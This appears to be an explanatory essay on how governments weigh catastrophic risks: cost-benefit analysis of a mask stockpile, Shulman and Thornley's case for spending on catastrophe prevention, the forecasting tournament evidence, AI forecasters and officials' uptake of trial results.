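Suppose that the stockpile of masks, gowns and gloves costs £500 million to buy and £60 million a year to store and replace, and would save 2,000 lives in a pandemic. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a pandemic is 3 per cent, the figure officials gave Britain's health secretary in 2018.

The stockpile prevents an expected 60 deaths a year (3 per cent of 2,000), worth £120 million at £2 million each. Over 20 years, under the February 2026 rates, the benefits have a present value of £2.06 billion and the costs £1.35 billion. The net present social value is £0.71 billion and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.5, so the stockpile passes. At the new 3 per cent rate the costs rise to £1.39 billion, which hardly changes the result.

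The Treasury also requires a "switching value", the value of an assumption at which an option stops being good value. For the annual chance of a pandemic, it is about 2 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, half the official figure, the benefits fall to £1.03 billion and the stockpile is no longer good value.

It could also fail if officials valued the years of healthy life gained instead of the number of deaths prevented. The Treasury has used a figure of about £70,000 for a year of life in good health. If most of the people saved were old or ill and gained ten such years each, preventing a death would be worth £0.7 million instead of £2 million, and the yearly benefit would be £42 million, less than the running costs. The health service normally pays only around £30,000 for a healthy year gained from a new medicine, so a health economist could reasonably ask why the government should pay more for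 a healthy year gained from masks than for one gained from a cancer drug.

But the calculation counts only deaths, so it could badly understate the benefits of the masks. If they also cut an economic cost the size of Covid-19's £376 billion by 1 per cent, that would add £113 million a year in expected benefits, nearly as much as the benefit from lives saved at the higher value.

### Shulman and Thornley's argument

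In their 2023 paper *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley applied this reasoning to the largest dangers. They argued that, by the values federal agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters just to protect Americans who are alive now. Arguments for preventing human extinction often rest on the enormous number of people who might live in future, but theirs does not count them.

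Shulman and Thornley drew on published estimates of the risk, including those in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from advanced AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, or nearly 2 per cent per decade if the risk were spread evenly. Shulman and Thornley proposed measures that they thought would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade.

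The United States has about 340 million people, so reducing the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points prevents 340,000 expected deaths. At $400 billion, that is about $1.2 million per death prevented, less than a tenth of the $13.7 million that the Department of Transportation would pay. The cost is about $118 per person per year for ten years.

The conclusion survives a large error in the estimate. If the measures lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, each expected death prevented would cost $11.8 million and the programme would still just pass. At 0.001 points the cost would be $118 million and it would clearly fail. The break-even point is about 0.0086 points, or 1 in 11,600. What that means in practice depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

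| Chance this decade of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Share of that risk the $400 billion must remove |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 86% |

On Ord's figures, the programme would be worth the money even if it removed only a small part of the risk, but if the risk is 1 in 10,000, it would have to remove nearly all of it, which is not credible. These calculations leave out catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. Such catastrophes are more likely, and including them would strengthen the case for the programme.

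The argument is weaker with the value Britain places on preventing a death. If Britain spent the same £900 or so per person and got the same 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefit to each resident would be worth £2,000. The programme would still pass, but its benefits would be about twice its costs instead of more than ten times. Britain would also have to assume that other countries were paying their share, since it could hardly reduce the risk that much alone.

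### Guesses, tiny chances and wasted money

Nobody has records from which to calculate the chance of an AI disaster, so Shulman and Thornley's probabilities are judgements, and whether anyone can make such judgements well over decades is a separate question. Officials cannot avoid the problem by ignoring the danger, because that amounts to giving it a probability of zero. A better response is to calculate a switching value, the probability above which the spending is worthwhile. Officials then only have to judge whether the risk is above, say, 1 in 1,000, which is easier than estimating it exactly. This helps when the risk is far from the threshold, but it is often close under the values used in British cost-benefit analysis or a sceptical view of the risk.

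Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss can also produce almost any answer. Counting only living Americans caps the loss at 340 million lives, or about $4,700 trillion at the official value of a life. Even so, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk is worth $4.7 million and a one-in-a-million reduction is worth $4.7 billion, and no official can tell those two probabilities apart. A department could defend almost any project by claiming the larger one. The sensible rule is to ignore benefits that depend on a probability nobody can support with evidence, even though this will sometimes mean rejecting a good project.

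The official value of a life, $13.7 million, is also based on what people will pay to reduce small risks, and most people could not pay that much to avoid certain death. This matters less at the scale Shulman and Thornley propose, where the question is whether an American would pay $118 a year to lower their chance of dying in a catastrophe this decade by 1 in 1,000. Many people pay more than that for car insurance.

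Estimating whether the spending would work is harder. The benefit in the formula comes from lowering the probability of a catastrophe, so a large danger does not justify spending on its own. Britain had stocks of protective equipment in 2020 and still had trouble getting them to the places that needed them. Some spending could even raise the risk, for example if a laboratory studying dangerous viruses had a leak. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a guess about what a bundle of measures would achieve, and it is the least certain number in their argument. Officials can reduce part of this uncertainty by judging each measure separately and setting targets they can check, such as how quickly a country detects a new virus. The Green Book also requires them to raise their estimates of costs and lower their estimates of benefits, to allow for optimism. For nuclear war or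 AI, though, officials may have nothing useful to measure until it is too late.

Even a sound proposal, such as one with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5, can lose to a better one when the budget is fixed, or fail because of the kind of political pressures that left Britain's pandemic plans unfinished.

### What future generations add

Officials already give some weight to people not yet born, since they count discounted benefits that arrive in 80 years. But they assume those people will exist. Since 2018 they have also ignored benefits more than 125 years away, according to HM Treasury. In the standard calculation, the only difference between a disaster that kills 99 per cent of the population and one that kills everyone is the last 1 per cent of deaths.

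Some measures look worthwhile only if that difference matters. Suppose a shelter could protect 10,000 people in a catastrophe that would kill everyone else, and the chance of such a catastrophe this decade is 0.1 per cent. The shelter would save 10 lives in expectation, which the British government values at £20 million, so a department could not justify spending more than that. The shelter could be worth far more to someone who cares whether humanity continues.

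Shulman and Thornley accept this but don't think governments should act on the full argument. Doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments add to their cost-benefit analysis only what citizens are willing to pay for humanity's survival, which might be enough for a few shelters. They expect most of the risk reduction to come from ordinary cost-benefit analysis anyway. This seems right for pandemics, where living people have most to gain, but less certain for dangers unlikely to arrive for several decades.

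The Treasury has made a much smaller adjustment for later generations. Under the February 2026 rules, officials were to repeat the calculation without the 0.5 per cent for impatience for projects lasting more than 50 years. That raises the present value of £1 billion in 100 years from about £51 million to £77 million. Freeman and Groom would abolish this test and have officials publish the undiscounted effects over time, so that ministers could discuss fairness openly. Beyond 125 years, they would replace the standard rates with a specific analysis of each project's effects on welfare. In *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), the IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, says decision-makers should see which generations bear the costs and risks, but that how to weigh them is still an open question.

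## Do forecasting and structured methods improve official judgement?

The case for a mask stockpile depended on whether the yearly chance of a pandemic was closer to 3 per cent or 1.5 per cent. Officials take such numbers from past frequencies, from experts or from their own judgement, and for a long time hardly anyone checked how accurate such judgements were.

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, on subjects such as whether multi-ethnic states would hold together and how fast emerging economies would grow. The specialists were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. Those who most disliked leaving a question open were especially likely to be too confident in long-range forecasts in their own field and to resist admitting mistakes.

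*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) is more cautious than the common claim that Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* proves experts do no better than guesswork. Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity and gave them no contest to win, so he measured how well they usually judged, not how well they could judge at their best. Bad forecasts are also hard to identify outside a study. An adviser who writes that something "might happen" could mean a probability of 10 per cent or 90 per cent, and if it doesn't happen, can say that it nearly did or soon will.

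### The IARPA tournament

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams put probabilities on future events, using whatever methods they liked, and the organisers scored them once the outcomes were known. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, each of which had a definite answer by a fixed date. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and others concerned the price of oil and clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea.

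The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (P(yes) − O(yes))² + (P(no) − O(no))²

Here P is the forecast probability, and O is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the other. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who puts an event at 90 per cent. If it happens, the score is

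(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

and if it does not, the score is

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.5. Some researchers count only the first of the two squares, which halves every score, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 90 per cent chance can expect an average score of 0.18, and saying 70 per cent out of caution would worsen that to 0.26. But a score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record of predicting sunrise is unimpressive, so scores are useful for comparing people who answered the same questions.

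The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the contest. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a degree and about two hours of tests. It ran experiments within the contest by randomly assigning people to different ways of working. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others joined teams of up to 25 who shared information and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year the project put the top 2 per cent, 60 people whom it called superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

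Mellers and colleagues reported these average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In a question's first week, untrained people working alone did little better than if they had always answered 50%. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week as those people did in the last, when much more news was available. The superforecasters did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if they had just been lucky, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found the same result two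 years in a row. How much of their success was due to talent is less clear, because the 60 superforecasters also got able team-mates and a flattering title.

The last step was statistical. The project gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. This makes sense because each person knows only part of the evidence. If ten people lean towards 70 per cent for ten different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would be surer than any of them. A common formula is

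q = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the average forecast and a, a number above 1, sets the strength of the push. With a = 2, an average of 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent. If all ten people had read the same newspaper article the push would be a mistake, so researchers choose a by testing it on past questions.

Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best method beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60 per cent and the other teams by 40 per cent. They attributed gains of roughly 10 per cent each to recruiting better forecasters, to training, and to having people work in teams or markets, and another 35 per cent to statistical processing of the forecasts. The statistical gain is especially relevant to a department with little money, because it came from arithmetic on numbers that people had already supplied. The other gains may not carry over as well to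 officials. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the participants were volunteers with above-average intelligence and political knowledge. Officials whose manager tells them to take part may try less hard.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The tournament became famous for the claim, made by the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius in November 2013, that its top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. If that were generally true, a government could replace many analysts with well-read amateurs.

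The best public evidence comes from a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official in charge of the programme, and his colleagues. They compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a platform on the US government's classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a $1 contract implies a chance of about 60 per cent. On 139 questions from late 2013 to mid-2014, the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the analysts' market. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* includes this figure. It is by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

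Their article was a reply to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb that found several problems with the popular version. Part of the gap came from the Good Judgment Project's formula for weighting and combining forecasts. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2 per cent of it. A commenter on the review added that nobody knows whether the analysts were answering questions in their own field, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble during a break.

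Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that no data compare superforecasters alone with the analysts, because the winning method pooled them with ordinary volunteers. The study also cannot be the source of Ignatius's figure, or at least not all of it, since fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when he wrote. The evidence supports a narrower but still useful claim, that outsiders without secret information, combined with good statistics, gave the US government better forecasts than its own market did. On the separate question of whether generalists beat specialists, Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3 per cent better.

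Ordinary intelligence reports are even harder to score, because most contain no numbers. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked experienced analysts to translate the wording of 99 forecasts from 41 reports into probabilities. The analysts' market was more accurate than the reports. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) objected that the five translators had written down their own forecasts first, and that the reports looked more accurate when the translator was a better forecaster, with a correlation of 0.98. Five people are too few to trust that figure, but whichever side is right, it is a problem for ministers if a report's accuracy depends on who reads it.

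### Rare and distant events

Most of the tournament's questions had an answer within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. Officials who work on catastrophic risk need estimates of very small probabilities, or of the probabilities of events decades away, and the tournament provides little evidence about either kind of forecast.

The scoring rule barely distinguishes between forecasts of very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent. In a year without the disaster, the first scores 0.0002 and the second 0.000002, a negligible difference beside the 1.62 for a single confident mistake. Yet the first forecast would justify ten times as much spending as the second. It would take several hundred independent questions of this kind to tell which forecaster was better, and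 there have been fewer pandemics than that.

Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 80,000 Hours considers it unproven that anyone can reliably do much better than chance on complex events more than a few years away. In a rare long test, Tetlock and colleagues scored judgements experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on which countries would get nuclear weapons but not on which borders would change.

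In 2022 the economist Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade each other. The debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

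The disagreement matters less for spending than it seems to. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the $400 billion programme that Shulman and Thornley proposed would have to remove about 1 per cent of it to pay for itself on the specialists' estimate, and about 7 per cent on the superforecasters'. A programme that removed 7 per cent would therefore pay for itself on either estimate, so the disagreement matters a lot only to someone who doubts that any programme could remove that much.

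In 2025 the organisers scored the questions that had come due. Specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well, and a person's short-range accuracy was a poor predictor of how large they thought the long-range risks were. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. This is only modest evidence against the low estimates of AI risk, because faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI will kill anyone.

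### Structured techniques

Forecasting tournaments help an organisation find out whose judgement to trust, while structured techniques are supposed to improve the reasoning of the people already working on a question.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A coordinator privately asks each member of a group for an estimate and the reasons for it, then circulates an anonymous summary and invites everyone to revise. After two or three rounds the coordinator takes the median or average. Because nobody knows whose estimate is whose, people can disagree with the most senior member without risk. In 1999 the researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of people's separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and equally accurate in 2. They were more accurate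 than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies, less accurate in 1 and equally accurate in 2. Many of the experiments used students answering factual questions, so it is unclear how much the method would help officials with harder questions.

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation for an event and every piece of evidence, then marks on a grid whether each piece fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. If farm workers fall ill with a new virus, the explanations might be a natural outbreak, a laboratory leak or an attack. A positive test for the virus fits all three, so it should not raise confidence in any one of them, though people who already suspect an attack may feel that it does.

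The technique did poorly in a controlled test. Mandel, with Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem that had a calculable right answer. Analysts who had trained in the technique and used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts worked far better, cutting the error by 61 per cent.

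In a pre-mortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly, and each member writes down why. This makes it acceptable to raise doubts that might otherwise sound disloyal. Klein and two colleagues tested it with 178 people who were judging a plan for a flu epidemic at a university. The pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment could not show whether the lower confidence was justified.

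The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted the government to use red teams regularly. Controlled tests of red teams in government are scarce, partly because no government makes the same decision both with and without one. The closest experiments concern a devil's advocate, one person whose job is to argue against a proposal. Charles Schwenk pooled such experiments in 1990 and found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues later found that someone who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing the part. That is a reason to fill red teams with outsiders who doubt the plan, instead of supporters taking turns to criticise it.

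### Why officials ignored the forecasts

The American market was accurate but had little effect on American policy. Between 2010 and 2020 it collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who traded in points because money would have created conflicts of interest. One interviewee in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) said that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. None of the paper's interviewees knew of any attempt to use the tournament's other main tool, the prediction poll, in which people type a probability. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market and then gave it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that the agency should do research rather than run a finished system, and the funding ended in 2020.

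Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Sixty per cent cited bureaucratic politics. Analysts build careers on knowing a subject, but a market gives a junior's forecast the same weight as a senior's. Some also fear that managers would use their scores against them. Fifty-six per cent said that decision-makers had little interest in probabilities, and 48 per cent said that people did not know how accurate the platforms were. Only 8 per cent mentioned that the platforms were hard to use or that a market gives a number without reasons.

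These percentages are less reliable than they look. Most interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts in forecasting, and the researchers mainly asked how to make such projects last, so they had to infer the obstacles from the answers. The ranking is still plausible, since a few briefings might have been enough if ignorance had been the main barrier.

The market format may also have been a mistake. Few people can join a classified market, so there is little trading and prices are slow to reflect news. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists problems that any successor would face, including whether to use polls or markets, which office should own the platform, who should write the questions, and how to get probabilities into the rules that analysts follow when they write reports.

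Britain has its own version, Cosmic Bazaar, a platform the Cabinet Office launched in 2020 on which officials forecast world events. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, it ranks users by accuracy, and it rewards confident forecasts more than hesitant ones when they are right and penalises them more when they are wrong. The Economist reported in April 2021 that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. This shows that officials will take part if invited. There is little public evidence about how accurate the forecasts were, or whether any minister decided differently because of them.

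During Covid-19, organisers in the East Midlands ran a smaller British trial, inviting trainee public health specialists to forecast the epidemic and the government's response. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* reports that the mailing list had 17 people and that the two rounds included 17 questions, all about events within the next three months. The trial showed that such a contest is practical, but it was far too small to measure any benefit.

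Some enthusiasts for forecasting think organisations should not run these contests at all. Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, wrote in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that few organisations had tried them and most of those had given up. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), by Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, gives companies similar advice about markets. It lists probable reasons for failure, including poor software, the difficulty of writing questions that are both answerable and informative, and disruption at work. For example, a market on whether a project will finish on time lets staff bet publicly against their own manager. Samotsvety was much more confident that these markets fail to catch on than in any one explanation. Google ran two of the largest, and Asterisk's *The Death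 and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record there and at other companies.

The rarity of superforecasters also supports Story's advice. The Good Judgment Project found its 60 superforecasters among well over a thousand volunteers. A policy team of 200 that ran its own contest might find four people of that quality, after taking up the time of the other 196. Buying forecasts from outsiders with proven records would usually be cheaper. But an internal contest can deal with secret questions, and it gives officials feedback on their own judgement, which they rarely get any other way.

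### Forecasts for a few dollars

The price of buying forecasts has since fallen sharply. Since 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus has set AI systems against its own professional forecasters on identical questions, hiding the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. It scores the median forecast of ten professionals against the median of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93 per cent of the time. The best individual forecasters were still people, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A larger team made up of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

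On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. A year earlier, a bot built by Metaculus finished 37th of 551 in the summer cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, told reporters he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times.

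In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from a separate test. Several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, though the human forecasts dated from 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate from them. *The copier line* found that, on questions taken from prediction markets, 442 of the 527 forecasters in the test did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Where a busy market exists, an official can therefore get an excellent forecast by looking up the price. AI forecasters are more valuable on the thousands of questions that no market covers.

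Governments have begun to hire AI forecasting companies. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, but does not describe the work.

Even with excellent forecasts of this kind, a minister would not know whether to buy the masks. That decision needs a conditional forecast of how many people would die in a pandemic with the stockpile and how many without it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that the AI systems of about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

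Governments tend to buy masks when a pandemic looks likely, so a correct forecast might give a higher chance of a pandemic in years when Britain has a stockpile than in years when it does not. That difference would not mean that masks cause pandemics. A causal forecast has to hold everything else fixed, including the fear that prompted the purchase. One company tries to do this by having an AI work through many combinations of circumstances, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

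Alexander also reports that human and machine forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, during the year, and it solved one. The usual method of starting from past frequencies may work badly in a field that is speeding up. The underestimates may also come from a single large mistake that affects many questions at once. Either way, officials who work on AI risk should be more suspicious of forecasts of AI progress than of forecasts of elections or oil prices.

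Forecasting also depends on someone asking the right question. British planners had no scenario for a pandemic like Covid-19, and forecasters could not have given a probability for a danger that nobody had asked them about. AI may help here, since Mantic's co-founder says that the most advanced models can now write their own questions as well as answer them. In a morning, an official could get a list of a hundred ways a pandemic plan might fail, with a probability for each.

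Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that the main difficulty may be using accurate forecasts rather than producing them. Its author works with the forecasting company Preseen, so has little reason to play down forecasting. When forecasts are easy to get, a department will find it harder to plead ignorance, especially if it has to publish them. But officials can also easily ask five different systems, or reword the question, and put the most convenient answer in the submission. Departments could prevent some of this by fixing the questions in advance and recording every answer, but this rule would often embarrass the people who would have to impose it.

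## When do governments act on good evidence?

American intelligence agencies had an accurate prediction market and seldom used it. Governments also have more ordinary evidence from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets a new letter or service and compare them with people who don't. A good trial measures the effects of the policy itself, so it should be easier to act on than a forecast. Over the past decade, economists have run experiments and surveys on what officials do with trial results.

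### Telling mayors what works

In late 2016 Brazil's national association of municipalities held a convention for mayors about to begin four-year terms. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, used it to run an experiment with the mayors of 1,818 towns. They invited 881 of these mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described trials from several countries and handed out a short brief, which gave the main effect as a 12 per cent rise in tax compliance. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended.

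Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls. In the uninvited group, 32 per cent of towns sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, so roughly one in seven mayors who would not otherwise have sent reminders began to do so. Tax officials in those towns also gave more accurate estimates of what the letters achieve, so the mayors had probably passed the information on.

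The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Hjort and colleagues also could not tell whether the research persuaded the mayors or whether a bare recommendation would have worked as well. They chose reminder letters partly because letters are cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial. Timing may have helped too, since mayors at the start of a term are still deciding what to do with it, but nobody gave the same session to mayors halfway through a term.

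### Which messages American cities kept

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that uses psychology to improve public services. Such groups are often called nudge units because they test small changes in how governments communicate. In a typical trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines got the usual letter and others got a simpler one, and the researchers counted who paid within three months.

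These cities had unusually little reason to ignore the results. Their own staff had helped design the messages and had dealt with legal and political objections before the trial, and the evidence came from their own residents. The researchers began contacting every department involved in March 2021, and after a year of emails and phone calls they knew what had happened in all 73 cases. The cities went on to use a tested message in 20 of them, or 27 per cent.

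| Trials | Share of tested messages adopted |
| --- | --- |
| New message did worse than the comparison | 25% |
| Did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| Did better by a statistically significant margin | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City staff from the trial had left | 19% |
| City staff from the trial still there | 33% |
| City had not sent such a message before | 12% |
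| City already sent such a message | 67% |

The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and nudge unit staff, to predict these results. These forecasters overestimated how much the size of the effect would matter. They also expected an existing message to raise adoption by only 11 percentage points, when the actual difference was 55.

When a city already sent a letter, somebody had the job of sending it, and after the trial the letter went out as before with better wording. When a message was created for the trial, nobody had the job of sending it once the trial ended, and in nearly all of those cases the city stopped sending anything. DellaVigna and colleagues call this organisational inertia. Printing costs do not seem to explain the gap in adoption between existing and new messages, because it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. The same gap appeared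 between departments of a single city, so differences in how well cities are run do not fully explain it either.

The trials were not randomly assigned to old or new messages, and cities may already send letters about the things they care about most. The finding that effect size mattered little is also uncertain. With only about 24 trials in each third, the rise from 17 to 38 per cent could be chance or a real and fairly large difference. The safer conclusion is that an existing routine mattered more than the strength of the result.

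Of 15 staff who mentioned their trial's results years later, 14 remembered them correctly, so ignorance was not the main problem. The researchers also asked staff from 25 trials in which the city had dropped a successful message what would have helped. Staff ranked a decision by their leaders to make the message a priority near the top, and stronger evidence and reminders at the bottom. The cities got about a third of the improvement that adopting every successful message would have brought.

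DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found some sign of the same pattern. The research session seemed to persuade towns more if they already sent taxpayers some kind of message, which may be why a single session had any effect.

### How officials read a result

Even an official who is free to act has to decide how much one study should change their mind. The standard answer depends on how uncertain the official and the study each are:

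new belief = old belief + k × (study result − old belief)

k = V(old) ÷ (V(old) + V(study))

Here V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an official thinks that a programme raises school enrolment by 3 points, and a new study estimates 5 points. If the two are equally uncertain, k is 0.5 and the official should now believe 4. If the study has four times the variance, k falls to 0.2 and the official should believe 3.4.

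Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how closely people follow this rule. Their 400 participants came from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff or researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw invented results that were better or worse than they expected, and then gave their probabilities again.

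People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and they paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, someone with both biases would expect an effect of 4.5 points, when Bayes' rule gives 4.1, and would be too sure of that estimate. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain despite knowing less about the programmes.

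These findings depend partly on how the researchers treated erratic answers, since only 55 per cent of the values of k fell between 0 and 1, as all of them should. The preference for good news is also disputed. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues gave 764 Brazilian officials real results about programmes for young children and found no sign of it. Both teams found that officials underrate precision. One study shown to the Brazilian officials had 38 times as many participants as another, so they should have given it 38 times as much weight relative to their existing beliefs, but they gave it about five times as much.

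Officials also struggle to take the size of a benefit into account. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, showed 191 senior US federal employees descriptions of invented programmes and asked for the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and whether they changed the final goal or only a step towards it. The best version of a programme did 1,000 times as much good as the worst, but by the study's estimate, officials would have paid only about ten times as much for it.

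Some of this may be reasonable, since no department can spend 1,000 times as much on one programme as on another. But officials' answers changed when the same facts were presented differently. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised the tenfold difference to roughly sixtyfold, and showing the yearly cost per beneficiary raised it to about fortyfold. The choices were hypothetical and 13 per cent of invited officials took part, so the size of the improvement in real budgets is unknown. Still, a table that compares options in the same units costs a department almost nothing.

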